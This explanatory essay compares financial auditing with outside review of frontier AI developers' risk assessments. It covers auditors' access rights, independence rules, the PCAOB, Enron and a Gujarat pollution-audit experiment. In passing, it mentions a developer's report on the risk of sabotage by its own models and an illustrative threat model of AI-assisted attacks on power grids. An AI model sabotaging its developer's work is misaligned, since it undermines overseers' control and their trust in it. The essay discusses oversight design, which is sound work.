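# Financial audit as a model for reviewing AI risk assessments: access to records, independence and graded opinions

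## What does a financial audit do, and what would be its counterpart in AI?

In a financial audit, outside accountants examine a company's accounts. The company's managers prepare the accounts, which show what it earned, owns and owes. The auditor checks them against accounting standards and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the ledgers, contracts and bank records themselves. Most countries require companies that sell shares to the public to be audited every year.

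Outsiders are in much the same position with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer publishes documents stating how much severe harm its models could cause and what it has done about the danger, but most of the evidence stays inside the company. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed to financial audit as a model for checking claims about AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) developed the idea at much greater length in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

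### The parts of an audit

Accountants class a financial audit as a type of assurance engagement, in which someone checks a claim for the benefit of other people. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the local edition of the profession's international text, lists five elements of every such engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report.

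*The five elements*, a guide by the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the three parties to an assurance engagement as the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In a company audit, these are the managers, the auditor, and the shareholders and lenders. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, so a check that managers commission purely for their own comfort is not assurance in this sense.

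A company's accounts remain management's claims throughout an audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Its basic standard, *AS 1000* (2024), makes managers responsible for preparing the accounts and the auditor responsible for expressing an opinion on them. An auditor who finds an error asks the managers to correct it. If they refuse, the auditor cannot rewrite the accounts and can only report the disagreement.

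Auditors rely mostly on samples, because nobody could recheck every transaction of a large company. They first work out where a serious misstatement is most likely, then design tests for those places. To test sales, an auditor might pick several dozen invoices, match them to delivery records and bank receipts, and write to customers to confirm what they owe. The PCAOB tells auditors not to assume that managers are honest or that they are dishonest, and to require persuasive evidence.

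Part of an audit is evaluating the many estimates about the future that accounts contain, such as how many customers will never pay, how long a factory will last, and what a pending lawsuit will cost. The model report in the PCAOB's *AS 3101* includes a statement that the auditor evaluated the "significant estimates made by management". An AI developer's judgment about the harm its models could cause is also nearly all estimate. Auditors have practice in judging forecasts, but they can usually compare them with years of earlier bad debts and lawsuits.

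Criteria are the agreed rules for judging the claim. Without them, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same accounts, and nobody could tell which was right. ICAEW lists five qualities that make criteria suitable: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

The auditor reports the result in a short letter to the shareholders and the board of directors. Under PCAOB rules, the letter gives the opinion first and then the basis for it, followed by the firm's signature, the date and the year the firm began auditing the company. In a clean report, the auditor writes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. The alternatives are a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a refusal to give an opinion. The opinion concerns the accounts, not the health of the business, so a company that loses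 money every year can still receive clean opinions as long as its accounts show the losses.

### Assurance and materiality

The PCAOB asks auditors to obtain reasonable assurance, which it describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who has obtained it can make a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the accounts present fairly the company's position."

Limited assurance is weaker than reasonable assurance, and accountants word their conclusions accordingly. US-listed companies publish quarterly figures that an accountant has usually only reviewed, mainly by analysing the numbers and questioning the finance staff. In the model report for these reviews, in the PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* (2017), the accountant writes, "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made". The accountant must add that a review is substantially less in scope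 than an audit. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants notes in its edition of the framework that, for past financial information, an audit gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, but writers on AI use both terms more loosely.

Both kinds of report contain the word "material". An error is material if it is large or important enough to change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. The test in the PCAOB's *AS 2105* comes from the US Supreme Court, which asked whether a reasonable investor would probably have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. To plan the work, the auditor has to turn this test into a specific amount. For a company with a yearly profit of $100 million, this amount might be $5 million, and a $50,000 mistake in the stationery budget would not affect the opinion.

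Auditors also set a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts, because errors that are too small to matter individually can matter when added together. The PCAOB gives conflicts of interest as a reason for treating smaller sums as material. For example, a payment of $50,000 to a firm owned by the chief executive's brother may well matter to an investor.

### How the US system came about

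Modern auditing developed in the nineteenth century, when investors were sending money across borders on a new scale, notably to build American railways, as Brundage and colleagues recount. Private accountants checked the companies' accounts. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required public companies to publish audited accounts and, through the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. The accounting profession continued to write its own auditing standards. That arrangement lost credibility in 2001 when the energy company Enron collapsed, having paid its auditor about as much for consulting as for the audit. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC, to register audit firms, write auditing standards, inspect the firms' work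 and discipline them. Another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards, which the SEC recognises as authoritative. The British counterpart of the PCAOB is the Financial Reporting Council.

The PCAOB, then a new regulator, adopted the audit profession's own foundational standards in 2003 as an interim measure and replaced them only two decades later, with AS 1000 (Federal Register, 2024). This history is relevant to anyone hoping to set up a comparable body for AI, because the PCAOB started with an established profession to regulate and a full set of working rules to borrow.

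### What frontier developers write

A risk assessment is a developer's documented judgment of how much severe harm its models could cause, with the evidence for it. Developers publish these judgments in several forms. They commonly release a system card, which describes an AI system's properties and risks, along with the system. In a risk report, the developer argues for an overall conclusion about a danger, as Anthropic did in its report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

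A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI model. A safety framework, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, is a developer's published policy on which risks it assesses and what it will do at each level of risk.

An example shows how these documents fit together. Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to assess whether its models could help people attack power grids, and to withhold any model that gives serious help unless safeguards block that help. Its staff write a threat model: a criminal group with ordinary programming skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a utility's software, write the attack code, and then spread through the network. They test the model on each step, and also test whether filters and account monitoring stop such requests. In the risk assessment, they conclude that the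 remaining risk is low.

That conclusion could be wrong in ways that a reader of the published version would not notice. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities and so underrated it. The filters in the test may differ from those in the product. Or the most likely attacker may be a foreign intelligence service that the staff left out of the threat model.

Publishing everything would not solve this. Brundage and colleagues note that developers withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because those details could help an attacker. They also point to a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing its competitors to release it. Investors came to want auditors in the same situation, where companies had good reasons to keep some information secret but also a motive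 to make themselves look good.

### The proposed correspondence

| In a financial audit | For a frontier developer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Risk report or system card | The claim to be checked |
| Internal controls, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment | Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and defences against theft of the model | The measures that keep the claim true |
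| Accounting standards | Safety framework or statute | The criteria for judging the claim |

Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements. They compare a company's safety and security measures, and its records of how it used its computing power, to internal controls. They also propose that auditors judge a developer against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, which implies that safety frameworks correspond to accounting standards.

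Under this analogy, a developer that honestly reported that its model was dangerous could still deserve a clean opinion, just as a company that honestly reports losses does. A reader who wanted to know whether the model was safe would have to read the assessment as well as the opinion.

The criteria are the weak point, because a frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it, whereas a listed company does not write the accounting standards that apply to it. Such a framework has an obvious problem with neutrality, one of the qualities ICAEW lists, and it may also be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They find that company policies and the frontier AI laws of California and New York fully cover only information security, while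 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers everything except the social harms. These categories are their own, and someone with a narrower idea of frontier risk would find smaller gaps.

The paper acknowledges that verifying a developer's claim has little value if the developer claims only that it thought about safety before release, so it proposes that auditors apply outside standards as well. *A new frontier*, an article in the American accountants' institute's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, describes the same gap. In it, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware explains that the AI vendor first has to consider its own risks, which then helps to determine the criteria for the examination. She calls this "scope negotiation". An auditor of listed companies would not expect to negotiate over which accounting standards apply.

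Materiality is also hard to apply to AI risk assessments. An auditor begins by setting an amount above which errors would matter. A reviewer could not do the same for a claim that a model gives a would-be attacker little help, because the claim has no natural unit.

### Who has drawn the comparison

In March 2024, NTIA called financial assurance "an obvious referent for AI assurance". It judged the US system of standard-setting relatively effective, while acknowledging its critics, and listed ideas from public comments as non-binding advice. One was an oversight board like the PCAOB, to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another would have public companies that work with AI assess their internal controls over AI risk each year, with an auditor attesting to the result, as already happens with controls over financial reporting. The list also included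 disclosure of each auditor's terms of engagement and methods, and a federal regulator with authority across sectors.

By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues had a full design for frontier AI auditing. They define it as a rigorous check by outsiders, who get deep and secure access to non-public information, of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. They borrow the terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance from financial auditing for a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They wrote that auditing in their sense did not yet exist, although they also counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, among the first audits at the lowest level. They do not treat financial auditing as a gold standard,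 and they discuss Enron at some length as a warning.

Many of the people who recommend financial audit as a model for AI would get work from it. The accounting firm PwC gave NTIA some of the warmest praise for financial reporting, the Journal of Accountancy belongs to the profession that would like to sell the service, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models. Their interest does not make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to look at how well financial audit works in practice before copying it.

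An auditor's opinion is useful to shareholders because the auditor has access to the company's records, has no stake in the result, and must give the opinion in one of a few standard forms. A reviewer of AI risk assessments would need some equivalent of each. The features to test are therefore access, independence and verdict, starting with access because the evidence for any verdict depends on it.

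## What may a financial auditor see, and what happens when the company refuses?

In the UK, an auditor has a legal right to see a company's records and question its staff. Auditors of US-listed companies see much the same material without such a right. Comparing the two countries helps show how much of an auditor's access comes from the law and how much from the company's need for an audit opinion.

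### The British right to records and explanations

Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 entitles an auditor to access the company's books, accounts and vouchers "at all times", in whatever form the company keeps them. Vouchers are the documents behind individual entries, such as invoices and receipts. The auditor does not have to wait for the year end or explain why a particular file matters.

Documents often raise questions that only a person can answer. If the ledger shows a payment of £2 million to a consultant on the last day of the year, the auditor will want to know who approved it and what the consultant did. The auditor may therefore also demand any information or explanation that he or she thinks necessary. These people must answer:

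- the company's officers and employees;
- anyone who holds the company's books or is accountable for them, such as an outside payroll firm;
- any subsidiary company incorporated in the UK, its officers, employees and auditor, and anyone who holds its books;
- anyone who was in one of these positions at the time the question concerns.

A finance director who resigns must still answer the auditor's questions about last year's accounts. Customers and suppliers have no such duty, so an auditor who wants a customer to confirm a debt can only write and ask.

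The person questioned must answer even if an honest answer might incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use the answer against them in a criminal trial, except one for an offence under section 501, such as misleading the auditor. This protection covers only criminal proceedings, so a company that had lost money might still rely on the answer in a civil claim.

Nobody has to give an auditor material protected by legal professional privilege, mainly confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. Suppose a customer is suing the company for £50 million and the managers have set aside £5 million to cover the claim. The lawyers' private view of the company's chances would be the best test of that estimate, but the company is entitled to withhold it.

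British law has less reach over an accountant in Singapore, so for foreign subsidiaries section 500 puts the duty on the British parent company. The auditor tells the parent what to obtain, and the parent must take all the steps "reasonably open to it" to do so. A parent that owns the whole subsidiary can usually just instruct the local managers. If a foreign secrecy law forbids them to comply, the parent may have no reasonable steps left to take.

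Section 498 requires an auditor who cannot get necessary information to say so in the audit report. Knowingly or recklessly leaving that statement out is a crime under section 507, so an auditor cannot lawfully hide a client's refusal to provide information.

### Penalties for refusing and for lying

The penalties for lying to an auditor are much heavier than those for refusing to answer. Under section 501, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. In the lower courts, the maximum prison term is twelve months in England and Wales and six months in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

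A person who fails to answer "without delay" faces only a fine of up to level 3 on the standard scale (£1,000 in England and Wales). The delay is not an offence if answering promptly was not reasonably practicable. The same maximum fine applies to a parent company that breaks its duty over foreign subsidiaries, and to each officer at fault.

A large company would hardly notice a £1,000 fine. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction, which is a more serious threat because judges can punish anyone who disobeys it. But an auditor who has to sue a client for one document would have good reason to doubt whatever else the client hands over.

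The two-year maximum sentence for misleading an auditor dates from 1976, when the offence in *False statements, etc. to auditors* applied only to company officers. By 2004, when Parliament rewrote the rules in *Auditors' rights to information*, the offence also covered employees and outside bookkeepers. The 2006 act kept nearly the same wording.

None of these versions lists the company itself among those who must answer. That gap ended the British prosecution of the camera maker Olympus, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Business crime* (2016). Olympus had hidden losses for 13 years in a $1.7 billion fraud. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) could not extradite the directors from Japan, so it charged Olympus and its British subsidiary Gyrus over documents that a director had given Gyrus's auditor.

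The two companies admitted the facts but argued that only the people listed in section 499 could commit the offence, and that the list does not include the company itself. The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed, and the SFO dropped the case in November 2015. A company can still face other charges, such as false accounting, but it cannot commit the offence of misleading its own auditor.

In a 2021 opinion article published by ICAEW, the author described successful enforcement of sections 499 to 501 as effectively dead. The author blamed the low maximum sentence, which gives prosecutors little reason to bring the charge after a big scandal, and noted that a shoplifter can face seven years. The author also called the rule on self-incrimination a "get out of jail free" card.

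The complaint about sentences is more convincing than the one about self-incrimination. Prosecutors can use a false answer to prove the offence of misleading the auditor, which is the offence the author wants enforced. They are barred from using it only for other charges, such as fraud, though those carry longer sentences.

The article gives no count of prosecutions, and "dead" was an exaggeration. In August 2021 Estelle Croft, a former finance director of the IT company Redcentric, pleaded guilty to seven counts of misleading an auditor under section 501. She received three years in prison for 13 counts in all, including false accounting and misleading investors, according to *Former Redcentric CFO sentenced to five and a half years imprisonment* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets.

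The FCA had also charged Redcentric's chief financial officer, Timothy Coleman, with one count of misleading the auditor. He went to prison for five and a half years, but the FCA did not list that count among his convictions. Prosecutors do use the offence, but here they did so alongside charges that carry longer sentences, which fits the ICAEW author's explanation.

Such prosecutions can be slow. In a later case, the SFO (2023) charged the former finance director of the bakery chain Patisserie Valerie and three others with conspiring to inflate the company's cash balances, partly by giving its auditors false documents, after an investigation that began in 2018. All four defendants deny the charges, and the SFO's case page, *Patisserie Holdings PLC* (2024), now lists a trial date of January 2028.

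Reform stalled in January 2026, when the government dropped an audit bill it had promised in 2024. Heidi Gallagher's *Audit Reform* (2026) lists the government's reasons as economic growth, the progress made since 2018 and a lack of parliamentary time. The bill would have replaced the Financial Reporting Council with a stronger regulator, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* reports that investor groups had wanted the bill to make directors more accountable. Ministers still plan to put the existing regulator on a statutory footing, but sections 499 to 501 had not changed since 2006 when the government's legislation site last updated the text in August 2026.

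### How auditors get access in the United States

Neither the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 nor the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has an equivalent of section 499. Listed companies must keep accurate books, but neither act gives the auditor a right to inspect them.

The auditor's access starts with an engagement letter, a contract between the auditor and the company. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1301, this letter must record the terms of the audit, including management's responsibility to make all financial records and relevant information available. At the end of the audit, managers sign another letter confirming that they have provided all of this. If they refuse to sign, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion.

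An auditor could in theory sue for breach of this contract, but its main leverage is the audit opinion. If the client restricts the audit, the auditor will usually disclaim an opinion or resign, and the SEC does not accept accounts with a disclaimer of opinion. A listed company without acceptable accounts is in breach of its reporting duties and may lose its listing.

In the US, Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's more detailed Rule 13b2-2 bars officers and directors from making materially false statements to an auditor, or from leaving out facts when the omission would make their statements misleading. It also prohibits pressuring an auditor to skip a necessary procedure.

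Coercing or manipulating an auditor breaks the rule if the person should have known that the accounts could end up materially misleading. A British prosecutor has to prove, to the criminal standard, that a person misled the auditor knowingly or recklessly. The SEC can bring a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, and ask a court to fine an executive or bar them from running a listed company. These differences probably explain much of the active American enforcement that the ICAEW author admired. Wilful violations of the rule can also lead to criminal charges, with a maximum of 20 years in prison.

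The rule may not apply to an open refusal without further pressure or deceit, because a finance director who tells the auditor "you may not see that contract" has not misled anyone. The auditor's remedy is then to withhold the opinion.

### What an auditor can say outside the report

Auditors normally keep a client's affairs confidential and speak to the public only through the audit report, so a company that refuses access might hope to replace its auditor quietly. Both countries have rules that make this harder.

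In the UK, these rules are in sections 519 to 525 of the Companies Act 2006. An auditor who leaves a public interest company, meaning a listed company, a bank or an insurer, must always send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. Auditors of other companies must do the same unless they leave at the normal end of their term, or leave for a routine reason and have nothing to report that shareholders or creditors need to know. The statement must include details of anything that shareholders or creditors should know.

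The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts or to apply to a court to block it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter", and can make the auditor pay the company's costs. If the company does not go to court, the auditor files the statement with the public register of companies. The auditor also sends a copy to its own oversight body at the same time as it sends the statement to the company. An auditor who fails to send the statement commits an offence and faces a fine.

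An auditor who has to explain why they are leaving can still say very little. The title of ICAEW's guidance for auditors, *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, suggests that many statements have been uninformative. A court can order an auditor to pay costs only for needless defamation, but that risk may also lead cautious auditors to write blandly.

When an auditor leaves a US-listed company, the company must announce it within four business days. It must also disclose any disagreement it had with the auditor in the previous two years over accounting or the scope of the audit. The company must then request and publish a letter from the auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account.

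Such an announcement can be expensive for a company even if the auditor has no power to search it. In October 2024 Super Micro Computer, a US maker of servers, disclosed that the audit firm Ernst & Young had resigned because it could no longer rely on what the managers and the board's audit committee told it. The shares lost about a third of their value that day. A committee of the board later found no evidence of misconduct by management, and the company filed its overdue accounts in February 2025 with an opinion from a new auditor.

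US auditors also have a duty to escalate illegal acts while they are still in office. Congress added it to the Exchange Act in 1995 as section 10A. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must first work out whether the act is likely to have happened and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must then tell management and make sure the audit committee knows.

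The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company fails to take proper action, and that failure is likely to justify a departure from the standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor proof that it has done so. If no proof arrives, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another business day, even if it has resigned.

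This procedure gives the company a chance to correct the problem before a regulator hears of it, and it protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in the report to the SEC. It covers only illegal acts, so a company does not trigger it by legally withholding a document or by taking a large but lawful risk. Section 10A also does not allow the auditor to warn the public directly.

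### China's refusal to allow inspections

A dispute between the United States and China shows what can happen when refusing access has serious consequences, though it concerned a regulator's access to auditors rather than an auditor's access to a company. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the PCAOB inspect foreign audit firms too, by reading the working papers in which they record their evidence. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities cited national sovereignty and state secrecy laws to block inspections of firms in mainland China, and of Hong Kong firms' audits of clients with mainland operations.

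US regulators had a legal right to the audit papers and could impose some penalties. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the largest audit firms for withholding working papers from its investigations. Four settled in 2015 for $500,000 each and agreed to follow a procedure for future requests. The settlement helped the SEC obtain some documents, but PCAOB inspectors still could not carry out full inspections. The firms could say that Chinese law forbade them to comply, and their clients' shares meanwhile continued to trade in New York.

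In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row because of a foreign government's position.

The PCAOB determined in December 2021 that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the SEC began to name the companies that used them. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 PCAOB employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. The PCAOB withdrew its determination in December 2022. That month Congress also shortened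 the period before a ban from three years to two.

The inspectors reviewed eight audits by KPMG's mainland China firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Investors had relied on these firms' work for years without any such inspection.

By the end of 2024 the PCAOB had not reinstated its finding, and the SEC had not banned trading in any company's shares under the act, but some companies left the New York Stock Exchange anyway. Two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist. They cited the cost and administrative burden, but the timing suggests that the inspections may have mattered too. Threatening to remove a company from the market does not work if the company is willing to leave.

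### Why companies open their books

Companies seem to give auditors access mainly because of the consequences of having no valid audit opinion. US auditors get access without a statutory right to it, while British auditors have a statutory right, but someone who simply refuses faces only a £1,000 fine. In the Chinese case, a right to inspect and fines on the audit firms achieved little for years, but a threat to the companies' listings led to an agreement in less than two years. The threat may not have been the only cause, since other things changed over that period, including China's own need for foreign capital.

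Withholding an opinion works only when the auditor knows that something is missing. If a manager supplies a forged bank statement, the auditor may not detect it and may give the company a clean opinion. Criminal and civil penalties for lying matter most in such cases, because the manager faces them personally. The right to question ordinary employees also helps, because a clerk may have less reason than the finance director to hide the truth.

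A legal right also makes it clear when a company has refused. If the auditor's access depends only on a contract, managers can present a refusal as a disagreement about what the contract covers, and an audit firm that wants to keep the client may accept that. Under section 499, the auditor decides what is necessary. A contract or statute could give a reviewer of AI risk assessments the same right, but that right would be weak unless the developer needed the reviewer's opinion for something it valued, such as permission to release a model.

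## Who may audit a company, who pays, and who checks the auditor?

An auditor who has seen all of a company's records may still give it an undeserved clean opinion for fear of losing its business. US law tries to prevent this by restricting who may audit a listed company and by having the PCAOB inspect auditors' work. Many of the restrictions date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress's response to the collapse of Enron.

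### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed how aggressive Enron's accounting was and the possibility that Andersen's fees from Enron would grow to $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. A few weeks later Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its in-house accounting experts, off Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron's managers had complained about him.

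That November Enron admitted it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies.

Researchers disagree about how harmful consulting fees are. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying more of these services were more likely to report profits that just met or beat forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between the fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail.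 Andersen would have had a reason to please Enron even without the consulting, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year.

### The independence rules

The SEC does not accept an audit from an accountant who lacks independence. Accountants fail the general test in its Rule 2-01(b) if they are incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they are. The rule aims for independence "both in fact and in appearance", according to its opening note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021). Investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so they have to judge by the auditor's relationships with the client.

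Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, set out the questions behind the test in a statement, Munter (2022). The SEC considers whether a relationship:

- gives the accountant and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- puts the accountant in the position of auditing their own work;
- makes the accountant act as a manager or employee of the client;
- makes the accountant an advocate for the client.

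The rest of Rule 2-01 lists arrangements that plainly fail the test. The list is not exhaustive, so a firm cannot defend an arrangement just because it is not listed. The main specific rules, including those in Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB's rulebook, are as follows.

| Rule | Requirement | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01(c)(1) | The firm, the audit team, certain colleagues and their close families hold no shares in the client | The auditor profits when the client looks successful |
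| Sarbanes-Oxley section 201 | The firm does not sell the client bookkeeping, valuations and other listed services | The auditor checks its own work or acts as a manager |
| Section 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner leave the audit after five years | Familiarity makes the auditor less sceptical |
| Section 206 | The firm cannot audit a company whose top finance executive, controller or chief executive worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year | The auditor hopes for a job, or defers to a former colleague |
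| Section 301 | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers choose the person who checks them |
| PCAOB Rule 3521 | The auditor takes no fee from the client that depends on a result | The auditor has a stake in the outcome |
| PCAOB Rules 3522 and 3523 | The auditor does not promote aggressive tax schemes to the client or do tax work for its senior finance staff | The auditor defends its own advice or grows close to the people it checks |
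| PCAOB Rules 3524 and 3525 | The auditor explains proposed tax and internal-control work to the directors, who must approve it first | Managers reward a friendly auditor with extra work |
| PCAOB Rule 3526 | The auditor discloses its relationships with the client in writing | Directors do not know about a conflict |

PCAOB Rule 3520 ties these together by requiring a firm to meet every independence rule that applies to the audit, including the SEC's.

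The ban on shareholdings also covers people who might never work on the audit. A partner in the same office as the lead audit partner may not own any shares in the client, and neither may that partner's spouse. The rule also restricts loans from the client, because a lender has power over a borrower.

Section 201 bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, financial computer system design, actuarial work, internal audit, management or recruitment services, investment banking, and legal or expert work unrelated to the audit. A firm that valued a client's patents at $200 million, for example, would later have to check its own estimate as auditor. The PCAOB may ban other services. The rule would have prevented Andersen from doing Enron's internal audit work while serving as its auditor, but an auditor may still sell its client tax advice if the directors approve.

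Section 203 requires audit partners to rotate, but a firm can keep the same client indefinitely. Deloitte has audited Procter & Gamble since 1890. A new partner from the same firm may take a fresh look at the accounts, but will be reluctant to announce that a colleague got them wrong. The European Union requires most listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years, although member states can allow longer. The PCAOB considered a similar rule in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition from companies and audit firms.

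Under section 301, the board's audit committee hires the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee is meant to solve a problem that SEC commissioner Donald Cook described in a 1950 speech, when he said the auditor was "hired and fired by management". Cook (1950) also warned that in the most dangerous cases accountants might not notice that their judgment had been affected.

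The PCAOB adopted its rules on contingent fees and tax work in 2005. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2005), under Rule 3521 a firm is no longer independent of an audit client if the two agree on a contingent fee, such as a tenth of the tax the firm saves the client.

Under Rule 3526, a firm must disclose its relevant relationships before it accepts a new client and discuss their effects with the audit committee, according to *Communication with Audit Committees About Independence*. Mondaq's *PCAOB staff provides guidance on audit committee communications* explains that the firm must do this again at least once a year. The disclosure covers anything that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence", and it goes to the directors, so shareholders do not see it.

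Firms break these rules fairly often. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) records 110 possible breaches that Deloitte itself had found over 12 months, involving 67 clients, or about 3% of its audits of listed companies. Thirty-four concerned investments in audit clients, and in 21 of those the investor was on an audit team. In every case, the firm that led the audit, whether Deloitte or another, concluded that its objectivity was unharmed.

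Inspectors separately found ten cases in which Deloitte provided services without the audit committee's approval. The PCAOB cautions that a high count may reflect a firm's large size or good monitoring. Still, it is awkward that auditors mostly decide for themselves whether a breach has affected their judgment.

In 2020 the SEC relaxed some of its detailed rules on auditor independence but kept the general test. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, criticised the SEC for not considering whether firms were complying with the existing rules.

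### The company still pays

Under all of these rules, the company still pays for its own audit. Independent directors approve the fee, but the auditor usually wants the company to hire it again. If a partner has one very large client, losing it could end the partner's career.

The directors also rely on the managers' opinion of the auditor. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs during 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal discussions with management still played a meaningful role in how the chairs judged audit quality. A finance director who finds the auditor too demanding can use these discussions to say so.

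Outside investors may also put pressure on auditors. Private equity funds have been buying into accounting firms, and in 2026 PCAOB board member George Botic invited comments on what this means for independence, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on what happens when the client pays comes from pollution audits in India. In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

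They chose 233 factories at random for the new arrangement and left the other 240 as they were. In the new arrangement:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- a separate team went back to some of the factories and measured the same emissions again;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

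Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in smoke), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements during the same period. They reported more truthfully under the new one and did not change their reporting under the old one, so differences in the auditors' character or skill cannot explain the result.

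The factories in the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, presumably because an honest report exposed them to penalties. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the factory, and repeat measurements created a risk that inaccurate reports would be caught. The fixed fee was also higher than most factories had been paying, so auditors could better afford to do the tests properly.

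The experiment is strong evidence that letting a client choose and pay its auditor can corrupt an audit, and that the same auditors will behave better under another arrangement. The effect would probably be smaller in company audits, because large accounting firms face lawsuits, inspections and damage to a valuable reputation, and so have more to lose from a false report than a small pollution auditor did. Random assignment would be hard for a global bank, because only a few firms have the staff to audit one.

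A smoke reading also has a right answer that a second team can check within days, but two honest auditors may disagree about a company's estimate of future bad debts, which can't be checked that way. AI risk assessments would have the same problem. A second team could rerun a sample of a developer's tests on its model, but could not measure whether the overall risk was low.

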